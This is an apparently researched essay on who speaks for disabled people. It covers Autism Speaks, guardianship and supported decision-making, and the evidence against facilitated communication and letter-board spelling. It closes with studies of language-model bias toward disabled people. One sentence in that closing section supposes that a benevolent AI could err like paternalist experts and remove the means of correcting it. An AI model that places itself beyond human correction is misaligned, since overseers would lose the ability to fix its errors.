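Bob Wright, a senior executive at General Electric, and his wife Suzanne founded Autism Speaks in February 2005, a year after their grandson's diagnosis. They started with a $25 million donation and soon merged with three older autism organisations. The charity raised far more money than any group run by autistic people.

Autism Speaks raised much of its money by describing how terrible autism was for families. In *Autism Every Day*, a short film it distributed, Alison Singer said, with her autistic daughter in the room, that she had once thought of putting the girl in the car and driving off a bridge. In September 2009 the charity showed *I Am Autism*, in which a menacing voice, speaking as autism, tells parents it will bankrupt them and wreck their marriages. The songwriter Billy Mann and the film director Alfonso Cuarón,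 both fathers of autistic children, made it. Ari Ne'eman told Time that autistic people did not want to appear as "burdens or objects of fear and pity" (Time's *I Am Autism*).

More than sixty disability organisations signed the Autistic Self Advocacy Network's *Letter to the Sponsors, Donors and Supporters of Autism Speaks*, which asked donors to stop giving. The letter pointed out that only 4 percent of the charity's 2008 budget went to grants for family services and 65 percent to genetic and biomedical research, and that no autistic person sat on its board. The Arc, which was founded by parents, also signed, so parents were on both sides. Autism Speaks removed its link to the film.

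The letter also said that research did not show more divorce among parents of autistic children. Later studies disagreed. In 2010 Sigan Hartley and colleagues found that 24 percent of parents of autistic children in their sample had divorced, compared with 14 percent of similar parents without an autistic child. In 2012 Brian Freedman and colleagues found in a national survey that autistic children were about as likely as other children to live with both parents. Both results contradict the film's claim that autism would wreck every happy marriage.

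John Elder Robison, an autistic writer, tried to change Autism Speaks from inside. He sat on its science and treatment boards, which could advise its leaders but not overrule them. In November 2013 Suzanne Wright published an article that described autistic children as a national crisis, and he resigned. In *I resign my roles at Autism Speaks*, Robison (2013) wrote that he had defended the organisation for four years without any real effect on its leaders' beliefs. He supported research and therapy to relieve the disabling parts of autism, but thought most of the research the charity had funded did little for living autistic people. His main objection was that autistic people had no part in governing the charity.

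Readers' comments on the letter show how hard it is to speak for "the community". Many autistic people and parents thanked Robison. One parent said that Wright had described what many families go through, and that nobody would understand if they could not talk about it. Another commenter, who claimed to have led the neurodiversity movement before renouncing it, objected to Robison's "we" and wrote that there was only "I" in autism. Someone else suggested that the charity rename itself Autism Parents Speak, which would have answered part of the complaint. A mother has full authority to describe her own exhaustion, but less to say that her son's life is a tragedy for him.

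Autism Speaks changed slowly. In 2011, members of its science board asked for the word "cure" to be removed from its mission statement, and its leaders refused, according to Disability Scoop's *Autism Speaks No Longer Seeking Cure* (2016). It appointed its first two openly autistic board members in December 2015 and dropped the word the next year. By then one founder, Bob Wright, had stepped down as chairman and the other, Suzanne Wright, had died, so their departure may have influenced the new mission as much as the protests did. In March 2026 the Autistic Self Advocacy Network still counted only two openly autistic people among the charity's 27 board members. The two organisations can still work together. In April 2025 both signed AUCD's *Leading Autism Organizations Release Joint Statement on Upholding Scientific Integrity* (2025), a response to the health secretary's claims about autism.

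### The people who cannot join the argument

Some parents thought that public discussion of autism had come to focus too much on people like Robison. Their sons and daughters may be unable to speak, use a toilet alone or cross a road safely at 30, and may injure themselves or others. In 2019 a group of these parents founded the National Council on Severe Autism. It campaigns for more research, continued access to guardianship, and more housing of every kind, including large settings that self-advocates oppose.

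In 2021 a commission of experts convened by the medical journal *The Lancet* proposed the term "profound autism". Singer, the mother in *Autism Every Day*, was a member. According to *Developing a consensus research definition for profound autism*, the term would apply from the age of eight to autistic people who need an adult available round the clock, most of whom would have an IQ below 50 or little or no speech. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention then estimated that 26.7 percent of autistic eight-year-olds in the United States had profound autism. It counted children by IQ or speech alone, without checking whether they needed constant care, so its definition differs slightly from the commission's.

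*Autism Early Intervention* reports that treatment studies increasingly exclude children with severe intellectual disabilities and little speech, partly by setting minimum IQ scores and barring participants with epilepsy. Parents of these children may therefore learn even less from trials of behavioural therapy than other parents do.

In *Ethical Advocacy Across the Autism Spectrum* (2020), Matthew McCoy and colleagues call the parents' complaint partial representation, which means claiming to speak for a whole group while properly engaging with only some of its members. Amy Lutz, a co-author whose son is severely autistic, wrote for Penn Medical Ethics and Health Policy (2020) that the dispute comes down to who decides for people who cannot speak for themselves. Judy Singer, an Australian sociologist who helped to popularise the idea of neurodiversity, told Lutz that she had only ever meant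 people with average or high intelligence, and "can't speak for severe autism". *Neurodiversity*, an essay by a behaviour analyst, repeats the remark. But Singer's early use of the idea did not give her the authority to settle how far it applies.

Self-advocates answer that parents, too, represent only some autistic people, and that self-advocates' campaigns have often helped people with the highest needs. A good example is their campaign against the Judge Rotenberg Center, where many residents could not speak and some parents defended the use of electric shocks. They also say that not speaking is different from having nothing to say, and press for devices that let people communicate by pictures or typing. Some prominent non-speaking advocates type with a helper's support, using disputed methods discussed in the next section.

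Many self-advocates also fear that the label "profound" will lead schools to expect nothing from a child. *Autistic Perspectives on the Future of Clinical Autism Research*, a reply by autistic authors to the Lancet commission, complains that the commission gave only three words to more than thirty years of autistic people's own advocacy and scholarship, and placed them under parent and family advocacy. The reply adds that most autistic people's priorities concern law, policy and rights rather than clinical treatment. That may be true of the autistic people who answer surveys, but the parents object that those people do not represent their children.

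*Meaningful Fissures*, a response to McCoy and colleagues, suggests that the two sides may need different things and should have separate agendas. Separate agendas work well for services, since a legislature can fund both job coaching and round-the-clock care, but less well for guardianship or the use of shocks, where one law has to cover everyone.

### What the UN convention requires

The United Nations adopted the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities in December 2006, after negotiations in which disabled people's organisations took an unusually large part. Article 4.3 requires governments to closely consult disabled people, including children, through the organisations that represent them. In General Comment 7 (2018), the committee that monitors the convention specified that disabled people must lead these organisations and make up most of their members. Charities that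 provide services to disabled people do not qualify, and the committee tells governments to give their views less weight.

The committee accepts family organisations for children and for people with intellectual disabilities or dementia, when those people want their families' support, and says that relatives should help them take control of their own lives. This rule is sensible when a daughter can tell her parents that she wants their help, but it assumes her wishes are known even when she cannot say.

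Article 12 goes much further by giving disabled people equal legal capacity, the power to make legally recognised decisions such as signing a lease or refusing an operation. In most countries a court can take that power from someone who lacks the mental ability to use it and give it to a guardian, which is called substituted decision-making. In General Comment 1 (2014) the committee told governments to replace this with supported decision-making, in which the person decides, with help to understand, weigh and communicate the choice.

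Suppose a man with Down syndrome needs a cataract operation and has chosen his sister as his supporter. She asks the surgeon to use short sentences, shows her brother photographs of the clinic, and asks him to explain in his own words what will happen. The next day she asks him again with the options reordered, because some people repeat the last one they heard. If he says no, the operation doesn't happen, whereas a guardian who had taken the same steps could still overrule him.

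Nearly every country has ratified the convention, but few have done what the committee asked. Canada and Australia formally declared that they would keep some substituted decision-making. The United States signed it in 2009, but the Senate's 61 to 38 vote for ratification in December 2012 fell short of the required two-thirds. American self-advocates have therefore had to contest guardianship under state law. SABE objects in its *Position on Guardianship and Voting* that in most states the law can take away a person's right to vote because of a cognitive disability.

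### Jenny Hatch

Jenny Hatch, a woman with Down syndrome in Newport News, Virginia, worked in a thrift shop. In 2012, when she was 28, a car hit her while she was cycling, and she later moved in with the shop's owners, Kelly Morris and Jim Talbert. Her mother and stepfather thought she would be safer in a group home. They asked a court for guardianship, including the power to decide where she lived and whom she saw. While the case went on, temporary guardians kept her in group homes, where she lost her phone, her job and most contact with her friends. She kept telling people that she wanted to go back to Morris and Talbert.

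In August 2013 the judge gave weight to Hatch's wishes and let her return to Morris and Talbert. He did not find that she could manage without a guardian, although people often describe the case as a victory for supported decision-making. He made Morris and Talbert her guardians for a year, and told them to use that time to help her learn to make her own decisions with support. The guardianship ended after that year.

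Hatch's case encouraged legislators to recognise supported decision-making. Texas did so in 2015 and other states followed, including Virginia in 2021. Jonathan Martinis, Hatch's former lawyer, argues that schools too often steer parents towards guardianship as a pupil approaches 18, and that they should teach decision-making instead (Martinis (2024)).

The evidence that supported decision-making works is promising but thin. In 2013 Nina Kohn, Jeremy Blumenthal and Amy Campbell looked for studies of it in practice and found too few to say whether it avoids the problems of guardianship. Small pilots since then have mostly gone well, but they recruited people who wanted support and already had someone they trusted. Shogren (2023), who studies self-determination, told the Senate that both research and her own friendships supported the approach. People who make more of their own decisions tend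 to have better lives, but they also tend to have milder disabilities. None of this evidence is as strong as the randomized trial of home care allowances.

Kohn and her co-authors also worried that a supporter could steer someone while appearing only to help. Unlike a guardian, who has to report to a court, a sister acting as a supporter may not have to answer to anyone if she explains the options badly or frowns at one of them.

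### When nobody can know what the person wants

When nobody can find out what a person wants, even after a serious effort, the committee tells decision-makers to use the "best interpretation of will and preferences" instead of their own judgment of the person's best interests. If a woman who has never spoken relaxes whenever she is near water and screams in crowds, her brother can reasonably conclude that she would rather live by the lake than in the city centre.

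Her brother has much less to go on if she needs chemotherapy that will make her ill for months and may add two years to her life. Nothing she has done expresses a view about that. He can call his decision an interpretation of her will, but he will have to rely on his own idea of what is good for her. Calling the decision hers could also make it harder to hold him responsible. Peru and Colombia, which largely abolished guardianship in 2018 and 2019 respectively, let a judge appoint a supporter for an adult who cannot express any will. In a case like this, it is hard to see how that supporter differs from a guardian.

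The committee's rule still has some value because it makes people look for evidence of what she likes before they consult their own opinions. Institution staff who put everyone to bed at eight could claim to be acting in the residents' best interests, but not that this bedtime was the best interpretation of what each resident wanted.

### What makes a good representative

These disputes suggest four tests for someone who claims to speak for a disabled person, though hardly anyone passes all four: whether they share the person's condition, know the person well, will live with the results, and can be held to account.

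People First passes the first test and, because members elect their officers, much of the fourth. But it isn't accountable in the same way to people who can't attend and vote. A parent usually knows a severely disabled son best, and will have to look after him if his placement fails. That stake can also distort a parent's judgment, as when families keep someone in a workshop because they fear losing benefits. The Arc tries to combine the tests. Its current policy, *Self-Advocacy* (2020), says that organisations like The Arc must have self-advocates on their boards. This brings in people who share the condition, though perhaps not those with its most severe forms.

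Knowledge and accountability are especially hard to combine. The person who knows a non-speaking man best is usually the one who spends the most time alone with him, and is therefore the hardest to check. A judge can check that person's claims but may meet the man for only ten minutes. Autistic strangers may recognise that a noisy room is hurting him when his mother has always taken his behaviour for bad temper, but they may also assume that he hates what they hate.

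When people can choose a representative, their choice should count for more than any of these tests. Hatch had known her mother all her life and the shop's owners for only a few years, and she chose the owners. When someone cannot choose, courts could require an independent advocate to argue against anything irreversible, a safeguard that was missing in Ashley's case. They could also give that advocate a disabled adviser. This would be slow and expensive, and many parents would resent it. Pennsylvania's schools had similar objections in 1971, when parents demanded a hearing of their own.

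## Facilitated communication

In facilitated communication, a helper supports the hand, arm or shoulder of a person who does not speak while that person types or points to letters. In controlled tests, the words came from the helpers, who usually did not know they were writing them. Supporters believe the method has enabled thousands of people with autism, cerebral palsy or intellectual disabilities to communicate. If they are right, many of the people whom parents and self-advocates both claim to represent can speak for themselves.

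Many people who cannot speak use aids to write on their own. A woman with cerebral palsy may choose letters with a pointer strapped to her head, and a paralysed man may use a screen that tracks his eyes. Someone else may have to set up the equipment, but the user can then write with no one else in the room. Specialists call these aids augmentative and alternative communication, and there is good evidence that they help people with severe disabilities. The dispute is about methods that need a helper for every word.

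### From Melbourne to Syracuse

In the 1970s Rosemary Crossley worked at St Nicholas Hospital in Melbourne, an institution for severely disabled children. One of them was Anne McDonald, whose name later appeared on the newspaper column answering Ashley's parents. The hospital considered her severely intellectually disabled, but Crossley became convinced that she could spell if someone supported her arm. In 1979, when McDonald was 18, a court let her leave, and she went to live with Crossley.

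Douglas Biklen, a professor of education at Syracuse University, saw Crossley's work in Australia and described it in *Communication Unbound*, a 1990 article in the *Harvard Educational Review*. He reported that autistic people thought to be severely impaired were typing whole sentences. Biklen had long argued for teaching disabled children in ordinary classrooms, so the teachers and parents who most wanted his report to be true already trusted him. The method spread across the United States within a few years.

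They had reasons to listen. Pennsylvania's schools had turned away thousands of children who psychologists wrongly believed could not learn. In 1984 the education researcher Anne Donnellan had advised teachers who lacked evidence about a pupil to make the assumption that would do the least harm if it were wrong. Many activists came to express this as "presume competence". Reading stories to a boy who can't follow them wastes a little time, but a boy who could follow them may lose his education if his teacher never reads to him.

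The advice works much less well for a keyboard. If a teacher wrongly credits a boy with words his helper typed, everyone will act on the helper's wishes and stop looking for the boy's. They may also stop teaching him to use a communication aid independently.

### The hidden pictures

Some of the clearest evidence against facilitated communication came from people who expected it to pass testing. Staff at the O.D. Heck Developmental Center in Schenectady, New York, took it up in 1991 and wanted to prove to outsiders that it was real. Douglas Wheeler and colleagues (1993) tested the 12 best typists in the centre's autism programme with nine helpers, according to the abstract in SUNY Cortland's *Abstracts*. *Do Critics of FC “Presume Lack of Competence”?*, on a website run by opponents of the method, reports that nine of the 12 regularly typed full sentences or held long conversations.

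Wheeler and colleagues asked the typists to name pictures of familiar objects. A screen kept each helper from seeing the typist's picture. There were three conditions:

1. Only the typist saw a picture, and the helper supported his typing.
2. Only the typist saw a picture, and the helper could encourage him but not touch him.
3. Both saw a picture, sometimes the same one and sometimes different ones, and the helper supported his typing.

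A typist who was choosing the letters should have typed "key" when he saw a key and his helper saw a cup. Judges unfamiliar with the method scored 180 trials and found no clear case of a typist naming a picture that only he had seen. When the two pictures differed, the only correct names were for the helper's picture.

The trials in which the typist and his helper saw different pictures are decisive. A typist who could not read, or who was upset, might type nothing or type nonsense, but if he named a picture that only his helper had seen, the name must have come from the helper.

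In another 1993 study, Eberlin and colleagues tested 21 autistic people before introducing the method, with it, and again after 20 hours of training. Some helpers reported new abilities during the training. But when the helpers could not see or hear the questions, none of the 21 showed any unexpected ability to read or communicate.

### How helpers write without knowing it

The helpers in Schenectady believed firmly in the method and were distraught at the results. They had been misled by the ideomotor effect, in which a person's thoughts guide small movements she doesn't notice making. The same effect explains how people at a Ouija board spell out messages that none of them meant to write.

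A helper who expects the word "cup" may loosen her hold slightly when the typist's hand drifts towards the U, and resist slightly when it drifts elsewhere. She feels his hand move and sees a sensible word appear, so she concludes that he chose it. He may gradually learn to move his hand wherever she loosens her hold.

Burgess, Kirsch and colleagues showed in 1998 how easily helpers can write the answers themselves without realizing it. They trained 40 students with a video and asked each to support the hand of a woman they described as disabled and unable to speak. She was working for the researchers, who had told each student different facts about her that she did not know. Nearly nine in ten students produced answers that matched those facts, and most thought the answers had come from her. A helper's sincerity is therefore no evidence about who is writing, and neither is the helper's feeling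 that the other person's hand is moving by itself.

Systematic reviews published in 2014 and 2018 found no sound evidence that disabled people were writing the messages. In August 2018, the American Speech-Language-Hearing Association, which represents speech therapists, replaced a milder 1995 warning with *Facilitated Communication*, which calls the method "a discredited technique that should not be used" and tells therapists not to treat its messages as the disabled person's own. The new warning exempts people who type independently.

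### Test anxiety and typing alone

Defenders reply that the tests are unfair because autistic people are often anxious and may freeze when a stranger demands proof that they can think. Vikram Jaswal, a psychologist at the University of Virginia whose child spells on a letter board, argues that speaking children get years of practice at telling adults things the adults don't know, such as what happened at school, while children who don't speak get almost none. A hidden-picture test may therefore measure a skill that nobody has taught them.

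Both arguments could explain why a typist fails to name the picture he was shown, but not why he names the one his helper was shown. The Schenectady researchers had also let the typists get used to the room, kept the sessions short and allowed breaks. And it is hard to believe that a man who can discuss his feelings at length with his helper cannot tell her that he has just seen a key.

Donald Cardinal and colleagues tried to remove the difficulty in 1996 by letting 43 students practise over several weeks. Some students passed on words that their helpers had not seen. Defenders often cite the study, but reviewers thought its controls were too weak to rule out cues. If practice helps, the result should be repeatable under stricter conditions, but nobody has repeated it that way in the thirty years since.

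Some people who started with a helper now type alone, which is better evidence than typing with a helper. They show that a person who cannot speak can still have a great deal to say, which many experts once refused to believe. But typing alone now doesn't show that the words were theirs when somebody held their arm, because people can learn to spell during years of practice in which the helper is doing the writing. Nobody can tell whether they would have learned sooner with an aid they worked by themselves.

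### Accusations of abuse

In 1992 Betsy Wheaton, a 16-year-old autistic girl in Maine, seemed to type that her father and brother had sexually abused her. Lawyers asked Howard Shane, a communication specialist at Boston Children's Hospital, to find out who was making the accusation. He showed pictures to the girl and her helper separately, according to *An autism breakthrough, or an illusion?* (Oman Observer, 2026), a reprinted New York Times article. Every correct answer named what the helper had seen. The helper, Janyce Boynton, gave up facilitated communication and later became one of its best-known critics.

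Other families had to wait longer for a test. In 2007 police in Michigan arrested Julian Wendrow after his autistic daughter seemed to type at school that he had raped her. He spent 80 days in jail. In court, the girl could not answer simple questions that her helper had not heard, and prosecutors eventually dropped the charges. Such false accusations also hurt the disabled person, who may lose her home and parents because of something she never said. And if a girl really has been abused, a helper's invented account may make it harder to find out who did it.

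### Anna Stubblefield

Anna Stubblefield, a philosophy professor at Rutgers University in New Jersey, wrote about the ethics of disability and had trained in facilitated communication. In 2009 a student asked her whether the method might help his brother, whom the courts called D.J. D.J. was about 30 and had cerebral palsy. Psychologists had found him severely intellectually disabled, and his mother and brother were his legal guardians. With Stubblefield's support, he seemed to write essays and take part in a university course.

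In 2011 Stubblefield told D.J.'s family that she and D.J. were in love and had had sex. She believed he had consented by typing. His relatives asked him about people and events he should have known, got answers that made no sense to them, and eventually went to the police. That year Stubblefield also published an article arguing that opposition to facilitated communication can function as hate speech.

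A jury convicted her of aggravated sexual assault in October 2015, and a judge sentenced her to 12 years in prison. In 2017 an appeals court ordered a new trial because the judge had wrongly kept out evidence about the method, including an assessment of D.J. by Rosemary Crossley. The appeals court held that the jury should have heard the evidence supporting the defendant's belief in D.J.'s abilities, but it did not find that the method worked. In 2018 she pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, aggravated criminal sexual contact, and the court sentenced her to the nearly two years she had already served.

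Stubblefield thought she was freeing a man experts and his family had underestimated, and she had read a lot of history in which people with similar beliefs were right. But everything she knew of his wishes came from typing that she supported with her own hands. In 2009, a hidden-picture test could have checked in an afternoon whether the words were his.

### Letter boards without touch

The methods families use most today are the Rapid Prompting Method and the closely related Spelling to Communicate. In both, a helper holds up a letter board and uses speech and gestures to prompt the person pointing to the letters, without touching them. Soma Mukhopadhyay developed Rapid Prompting for her autistic son, Tito, and brought it from India to the United States in 2001. Elizabeth Vosseller, who trained with her, founded Spelling to Communicate, which has more than 900 practitioners in 31 countries.

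A helper who doesn't touch the person spelling can still steer them in several other ways. ASHA's *Rapid Prompting Method* (2018) points out that the helper often moves the board. The New York Times reporter watched Mukhopadhyay tap beneath a board and lean towards a letter as a young woman spelled. Mukhopadhyay and Vosseller accept that helpers can influence the answers, but they refuse to take part in tests like Shane's because they think the tests are too stressful for disabled people. By Mukhopadhyay's own count, only about 15 of the thousands of people she has taught, including Tito, went on to write or type alone.

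ASHA judged these methods more cautiously than it judged facilitated communication. It did not recommend them, because nobody had shown that they worked and they closely resembled a method that had failed.

In *Eye-tracking reveals agency in assisted autistic communication* (2020), Jaswal, Wayne and Golino tried to find out, without hiding anything from the assistant, who was doing the spelling. Nine experienced letter board users, aged 14 to 26, wore glasses that recorded where they looked. The same assistant read each of them a short lesson, asked 24 questions about it, and held the board while they answered.

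Jaswal and colleagues reasoned that following cues would be slow and full of mistakes, because for each letter the user would have to notice a signal for one of 26 options, work out what it meant and act on it. But the users typically took about a second to move from one letter to the next, and 94 percent of their letters were correct. On average they looked at 71 percent of the correct letters before touching them, typically about half a second ahead. They slowed down at the start of a new word and moved faster between letters that often occur together in English, such as "n" and "t", as fluent typists do.

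This is good evidence against the idea that most of the users held out a finger while the assistant slid the board underneath it, though one user looked at only 32 percent of the correct letters before touching them. It is weaker evidence about who chose the words. The assistant knew the answers to the factual questions, and nobody could check the answers to open ones such as "What's something you've had to wait on?" The rhythm of the typing suggests that a fluent speller was in control, but the assistant was a fluent speller too, and she might well have paused between words herself if she was giving cues. She had also worked with each user for at least two years, long enough for two people to learn signals that neither notices.

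*Of Eye Movements and Autism*, a critique of the study, compares the researchers to astronomers, who can only observe because they can't experiment on stars. But Jaswal and colleagues could have run an experiment by having the assistant leave the room during the lesson and come back to hold the board. The same glasses would then have produced much better evidence. The researchers did say clearly that they had picked skilled users and that the results might not apply to other people who do not speak.

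### What has happened when helpers did not know the answer

*Actually there are published authorship results for S2C/RPM… and they aren't good*, by another critic of the methods, collects several informal tests. Portia Iversen, who did much to introduce Rapid Prompting to America, describes one in her memoir. Researchers read Tito a story while his mother was out of the room, and he could not answer a question about it even when she prompted him afterwards. In Pennsylvania, teachers watched a boy get history questions wrong on a letter board until his helper asked for the answer key. In 2022 a federal judge relied on the teachers' account when he rejected the demand by the boy's parents that the school provide such a helper.

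None of these was a controlled test, and a nervous boy might do better once his helper relaxes. Tito did learn to write alone, so his case is also a reason not to read too much into a failure. Failing a controlled test is a reason not to trust the assisted words, but it does not show that the person has no language.

In 2018 a journal was about to publish a proper test of the method with a mother and her minimally speaking son, in which the researchers found no evidence of authentic communication. *Still no proof for facilitated spelling methods* (The Transmitter, 2026) reports that the mother then withdrew her consent because she thought other people could identify her, so the study was not published. A study of one pair would not have settled whether the method works.

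*The Telepathy Tapes*, a podcast that began in 2024 and was briefly the most popular in the United States in early 2025, brought the methods to a much larger audience. Its host set out to show that autistic people who spell can read minds. KFF Health News' *MAHA’s Treatments for Autism* (2026) describes how she showed different things to the speller and the helper, and the speller spelled out what the helper had seen. This matches the Schenectady result. The podcast presented it as evidence of telepathy, but a helper who gives cues would produce the same answers.

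Schlosser, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Review of Authorship in Rapid Prompting Method, Spelling to Communicate*, searched more than 5,800 publications for a controlled test of who writes the messages and found none that met their criteria. They advise people to stop using the methods, or not to start, until authorship studies show that the methods are valid.

In Thinking Person's Guide to Autism's *Facilitated spelling* (2026), the science writer Emily Willingham attacked the review. She pointed out that Schlosser and colleagues had expected to find few studies or none, and had excluded eye-tracking. She is right that a review that finds no studies is not evidence that the methods fail. But the leading practitioners have refused the tests for two decades, so they cannot fairly complain that critics have no results to review. Eye-tracking cannot replace those tests if the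 helper knows the answer.

### Whose words to believe

AAIDD's *Facilitated Communication and Rapid Prompting Method*, a statement its board adopted again in May 2026, lists eight national organisations that do not support the methods. It lists one that does, the Autism National Committee. Most of the eight are professional bodies, so an activist might see the list as another case of experts uniting to defend one another.

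The Autistic Self Advocacy Network's *ASAN Response To ASHA Position Statements* criticizes the American Speech-Language-Hearing Association (ASHA) for not working with self-advocates and for presuming, on too little evidence, that nobody who uses facilitated communication or letter boards is speaking for themselves. The complaint about evidence is wrong for facilitated communication, which has failed many controlled tests. It is fairer for letter boards, which hardly anyone has tested. The network sensibly wants professionals to assess each person individually, and a hidden-picture test is one way to do that.

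In September 2026 the network published *Why Wouldn't You Try It?* (Tino, 2026), a defence of Spelling to Communicate under the name of Gregory Tino, who had been silent for 24 years. The piece credits spelling with saving his life and describes how he became fluent with his mother and two practitioners. Spelling with three people makes it less likely that he depends on one helper's habits, but each of them could still be supplying words. The network summarises the piece as saying that it is dangerous *not* to believe in spelling. That is true if the words are his, but if they are not, believing in them means that nobody is listening to him.

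"Believe disabled people" is usually good advice about how their lives are going, as the dialysis patients and the people with spinal cord injuries showed. It doesn't help with facilitated communication, because the sceptics and the believers disagree about what the disabled person has said. In D.J.'s case, believing the typed messages meant believing Stubblefield. His mother and brother objected on his behalf, and he had no way to object himself.

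The same problem now affects politics. Health Secretary Kennedy's appointees to the federal autism committee in January 2026 include two non-speaking spellers. One of them, Elizabeth Bonker, types on a keyboard that her mother holds, and in April the committee passed a resolution that used her wording. She typed to a reporter that she can write without her mother in some settings, but not in interviews with strangers. If the words are hers, the committee has heard from someone such bodies nearly always leave out, but if they are her mother's, a parent has taken a seat meant for an autistic person.

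Experts' tests protected disabled people from having facilitators' words taken for their own. Any parent can repeat Wheeler and colleagues' experiment with a few pictures and a screen, so nobody has to rely on the researchers' opinion. In the case against Carrie Buck, by contrast, Arthur Estabrook asked a court to accept his opinion of her family after a day's visit.

Researchers can also look for hidden abilities without relying on a helper. In 2024, Jaswal and two colleagues gave 31 autistic people who speak little or not at all a tablet game in which they tapped letters that lit up one at a time. They tapped faster when the letters spelled a sentence they had just heard than when the order was meaningless. Many of them therefore probably knew something about spelling. Alexandra Woolgar, a neuroscientist at the University of Cambridge, is recording non-speaking people's brain activity to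 look for signs that they understand speech. She is also running blinded tests of assisted spelling but had not reported the results by July 2026.

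## Would a benevolent AI make the same mistakes?

The helpers in Schenectady were sincere, but they mistook their own words for the wishes of the people they were helping. The fourth premise of the argument from precedent is that a benevolent AI could go wrong much as well-meaning experts did, and could also remove the means of correcting it. The experts went wrong mainly because they did not know how disabled people lived, judged those lives by a poor standard, had professions and institutions to protect, and rarely had to answer to the people they decided for.

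Few writers have compared AI with the history of disability. Tang, Lin and colleagues come closest in *Cripping AI* (2026), where they argue that developers often treat non-disabled people as the authority on what is true, and disabled people as passive objects of protection. For example, developers often train tools for blind people on sighted people's descriptions. But Tang and colleagues write about today's products. Extending the history to a powerful AI that means well is an inference, and current models are only a rough guide to how such an AI would behave.

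### Knowing how disabled people live

Emergency staff greatly underestimated how many people with spinal cord injuries were glad to be alive. A benevolent AI would have much less excuse, because it could read every survey of disabled people's lives. It could also ask people in speech, sign or pictures, as often as they liked. Miller and Gwynne interviewed people in five institutions, but an AI could talk to the residents of every institution and to everyone who had moved out.

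People might not tell a benevolent AI everything, though. For *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), Taheri, Carrington and colleagues interviewed 12 disabled Americans about what they tell chatbots. The participants tended to state a need, such as a wheelchair-accessible place, rather than name a diagnosis. Some saw the chatbot as a nonjudgmental listener, while others thought about the company that keeps the record. The paper also cites a 2026 survey in which 60 percent of respondents would prefer an AI to a human for reading sensitive documents aloud, if the AI neither kept nor shared the images. Only 17 percent of disabled respondents would prefer the AI if a technology company received the images.

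Current models also learn from text that non-disabled people presumably wrote most of. Disability Scoop's *AI Has Ideas About Intellectual Disabilities. It's Not Always Accurate* (2026) reports that researchers at Special Olympics International and Oregon State University asked five popular models for stories about people with and without intellectual disabilities. The models, including ChatGPT and Claude, consistently portrayed the people with intellectual disabilities as dependent, childlike and in need of supervision. Some do need supervision, but Jenny Hatch held a job and knew where she wanted to live.

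For *DisaBench*, Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026) held workshops with more than 100 disabled people to find out how chatbots fail them. They put 175 prompts to each of three models, Llama 4 Maverick, Grok-3 and Phi-4. Two annotators judged each answer without knowing which model had written it, and another person settled their disagreements. They judged 23.6 percent of the 525 answers harmful, with rates from 16 percent for Phi-4 to 32 percent for Llama. About half of the prompts were designed to provoke bad answers, but even ordinary questions got harmful answers 13.9 percent of the time. One answer told a blind person to touch a hot pan to check whether an egg was done. Of two standard filters for abusive text, one caught 1 percent of the harmful answers and the other caught 2 percent.

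The annotators, who had a range of disabilities, disagreed on 27 percent of the answers. They agreed least about pity, where their agreement was barely above chance. An AI that asked every disabled person what counts as pity would therefore get many conflicting replies and still have to decide what to do with them.

Panda, Agarwal and Patel (2025), in *AccessEval*, wrote 234 ordinary questions and nine versions of each that mentioned a disability. In one pair, the first question was how parents can support their children's education at home, and the second was how they can do so for children with vision impairments. Another model graded the answers of 21 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Depending on the model, the grade was at least 5 percent lower for the disability version in 23 to 57 percent of pairs. These figures overstate the effect, because Panda and colleagues counted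 the falls without subtracting the rises. If mentioning a disability made no difference and the grades varied at random, many pairs would still show a fall. They did find a real average drop for one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, when questions mentioned vision impairments. The same model also suggested that people who cannot hear use software that reads text aloud.

Role play can reveal assumptions that might not appear in a model's direct answers. *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations* (Park, Beltran and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini to play four students working on a group assignment, one of them autistic. The researchers ran 120 simulations and questioned the characters after each conversation. The non-autistic characters reported difficulties in 58 percent of their conversations with the autistic student and 43 percent of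 those with each other. They said they treated the autistic student differently 77 percent of the time, yet the model had the autistic characters rate their treatment at 9.2 out of 10.

Park and colleagues recommend building Milton's double empathy idea into future models. That could replace one doubtful assumption with another, because Crompton's larger experiment did not confirm that mixed groups communicate worse. Developers who want models to respect disabled people will be tempted to train the models on whatever activists currently believe. In 1991, that would have included the case against cochlear implants.

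In one study, disabled people favoured an AI model's notes on ableist language over those of other disabled people. Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026), in *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, had GPT-4o write short stories about disabled characters. Disabled annotators with some training in disability or diversity issues then marked and corrected language that belittled the characters, as did GPT-4o. Just over a hundred other disabled people compared the two sets of notes, believing that AI had written both. Of these, 43.9 percent liked GPT-4o's notes best and 23.4 percent liked the annotators' notes best.

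However, they agreed with individual sentences in both sets equally often, about 72 percent of the time, so they probably preferred GPT-4o's notes because the writing was clearer and more consistent. The comparison was also slightly unfair to the annotators, because Smith and colleagues merged many people's comments into one set of notes, using GPT-4o for the first draft, and merged text tends to read worse than text written in a single voice. Still, the result is some evidence that a model can learn what disabled people object to.

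Most of these results come from models released in 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may do better. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5, on 26 benchmarks. Several of the benchmarks concern people's autonomy, but judging by their names, none is about disability.

### Judging a life by the wrong standard

Oralist teachers knew that their pupils signed to each other in the dormitories, but they counted only speech as success. An AI could likewise know everything about a person's life and still misjudge it. The best way to prevent this might be to use more than one standard. For example, the AI could tell a deaf baby's parents what surgeons, deaf adults and philosophers each think matters, and let the parents choose.

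Some models have already misjudged people's lives much as paternalist experts did. In *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) gave four models (GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B) facts about 64,000 people in 64 countries, such as their age, income and health, and asked them to predict how satisfied each person was with life. All four gave too much weight to poor health and too little to how free people felt. An official who made both errors would overestimate how unhappy a resident of Le Court was about his impairment and underestimate how much he minded being told when to go to bed.

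On average, the models' guesses were off by 1.57 to 1.80 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 1.37 for a simple statistical formula. The formula had an advantage because the researchers had fitted it to data from other people in the same survey. Poor health is also not the same as disability, though outsiders often confuse them.

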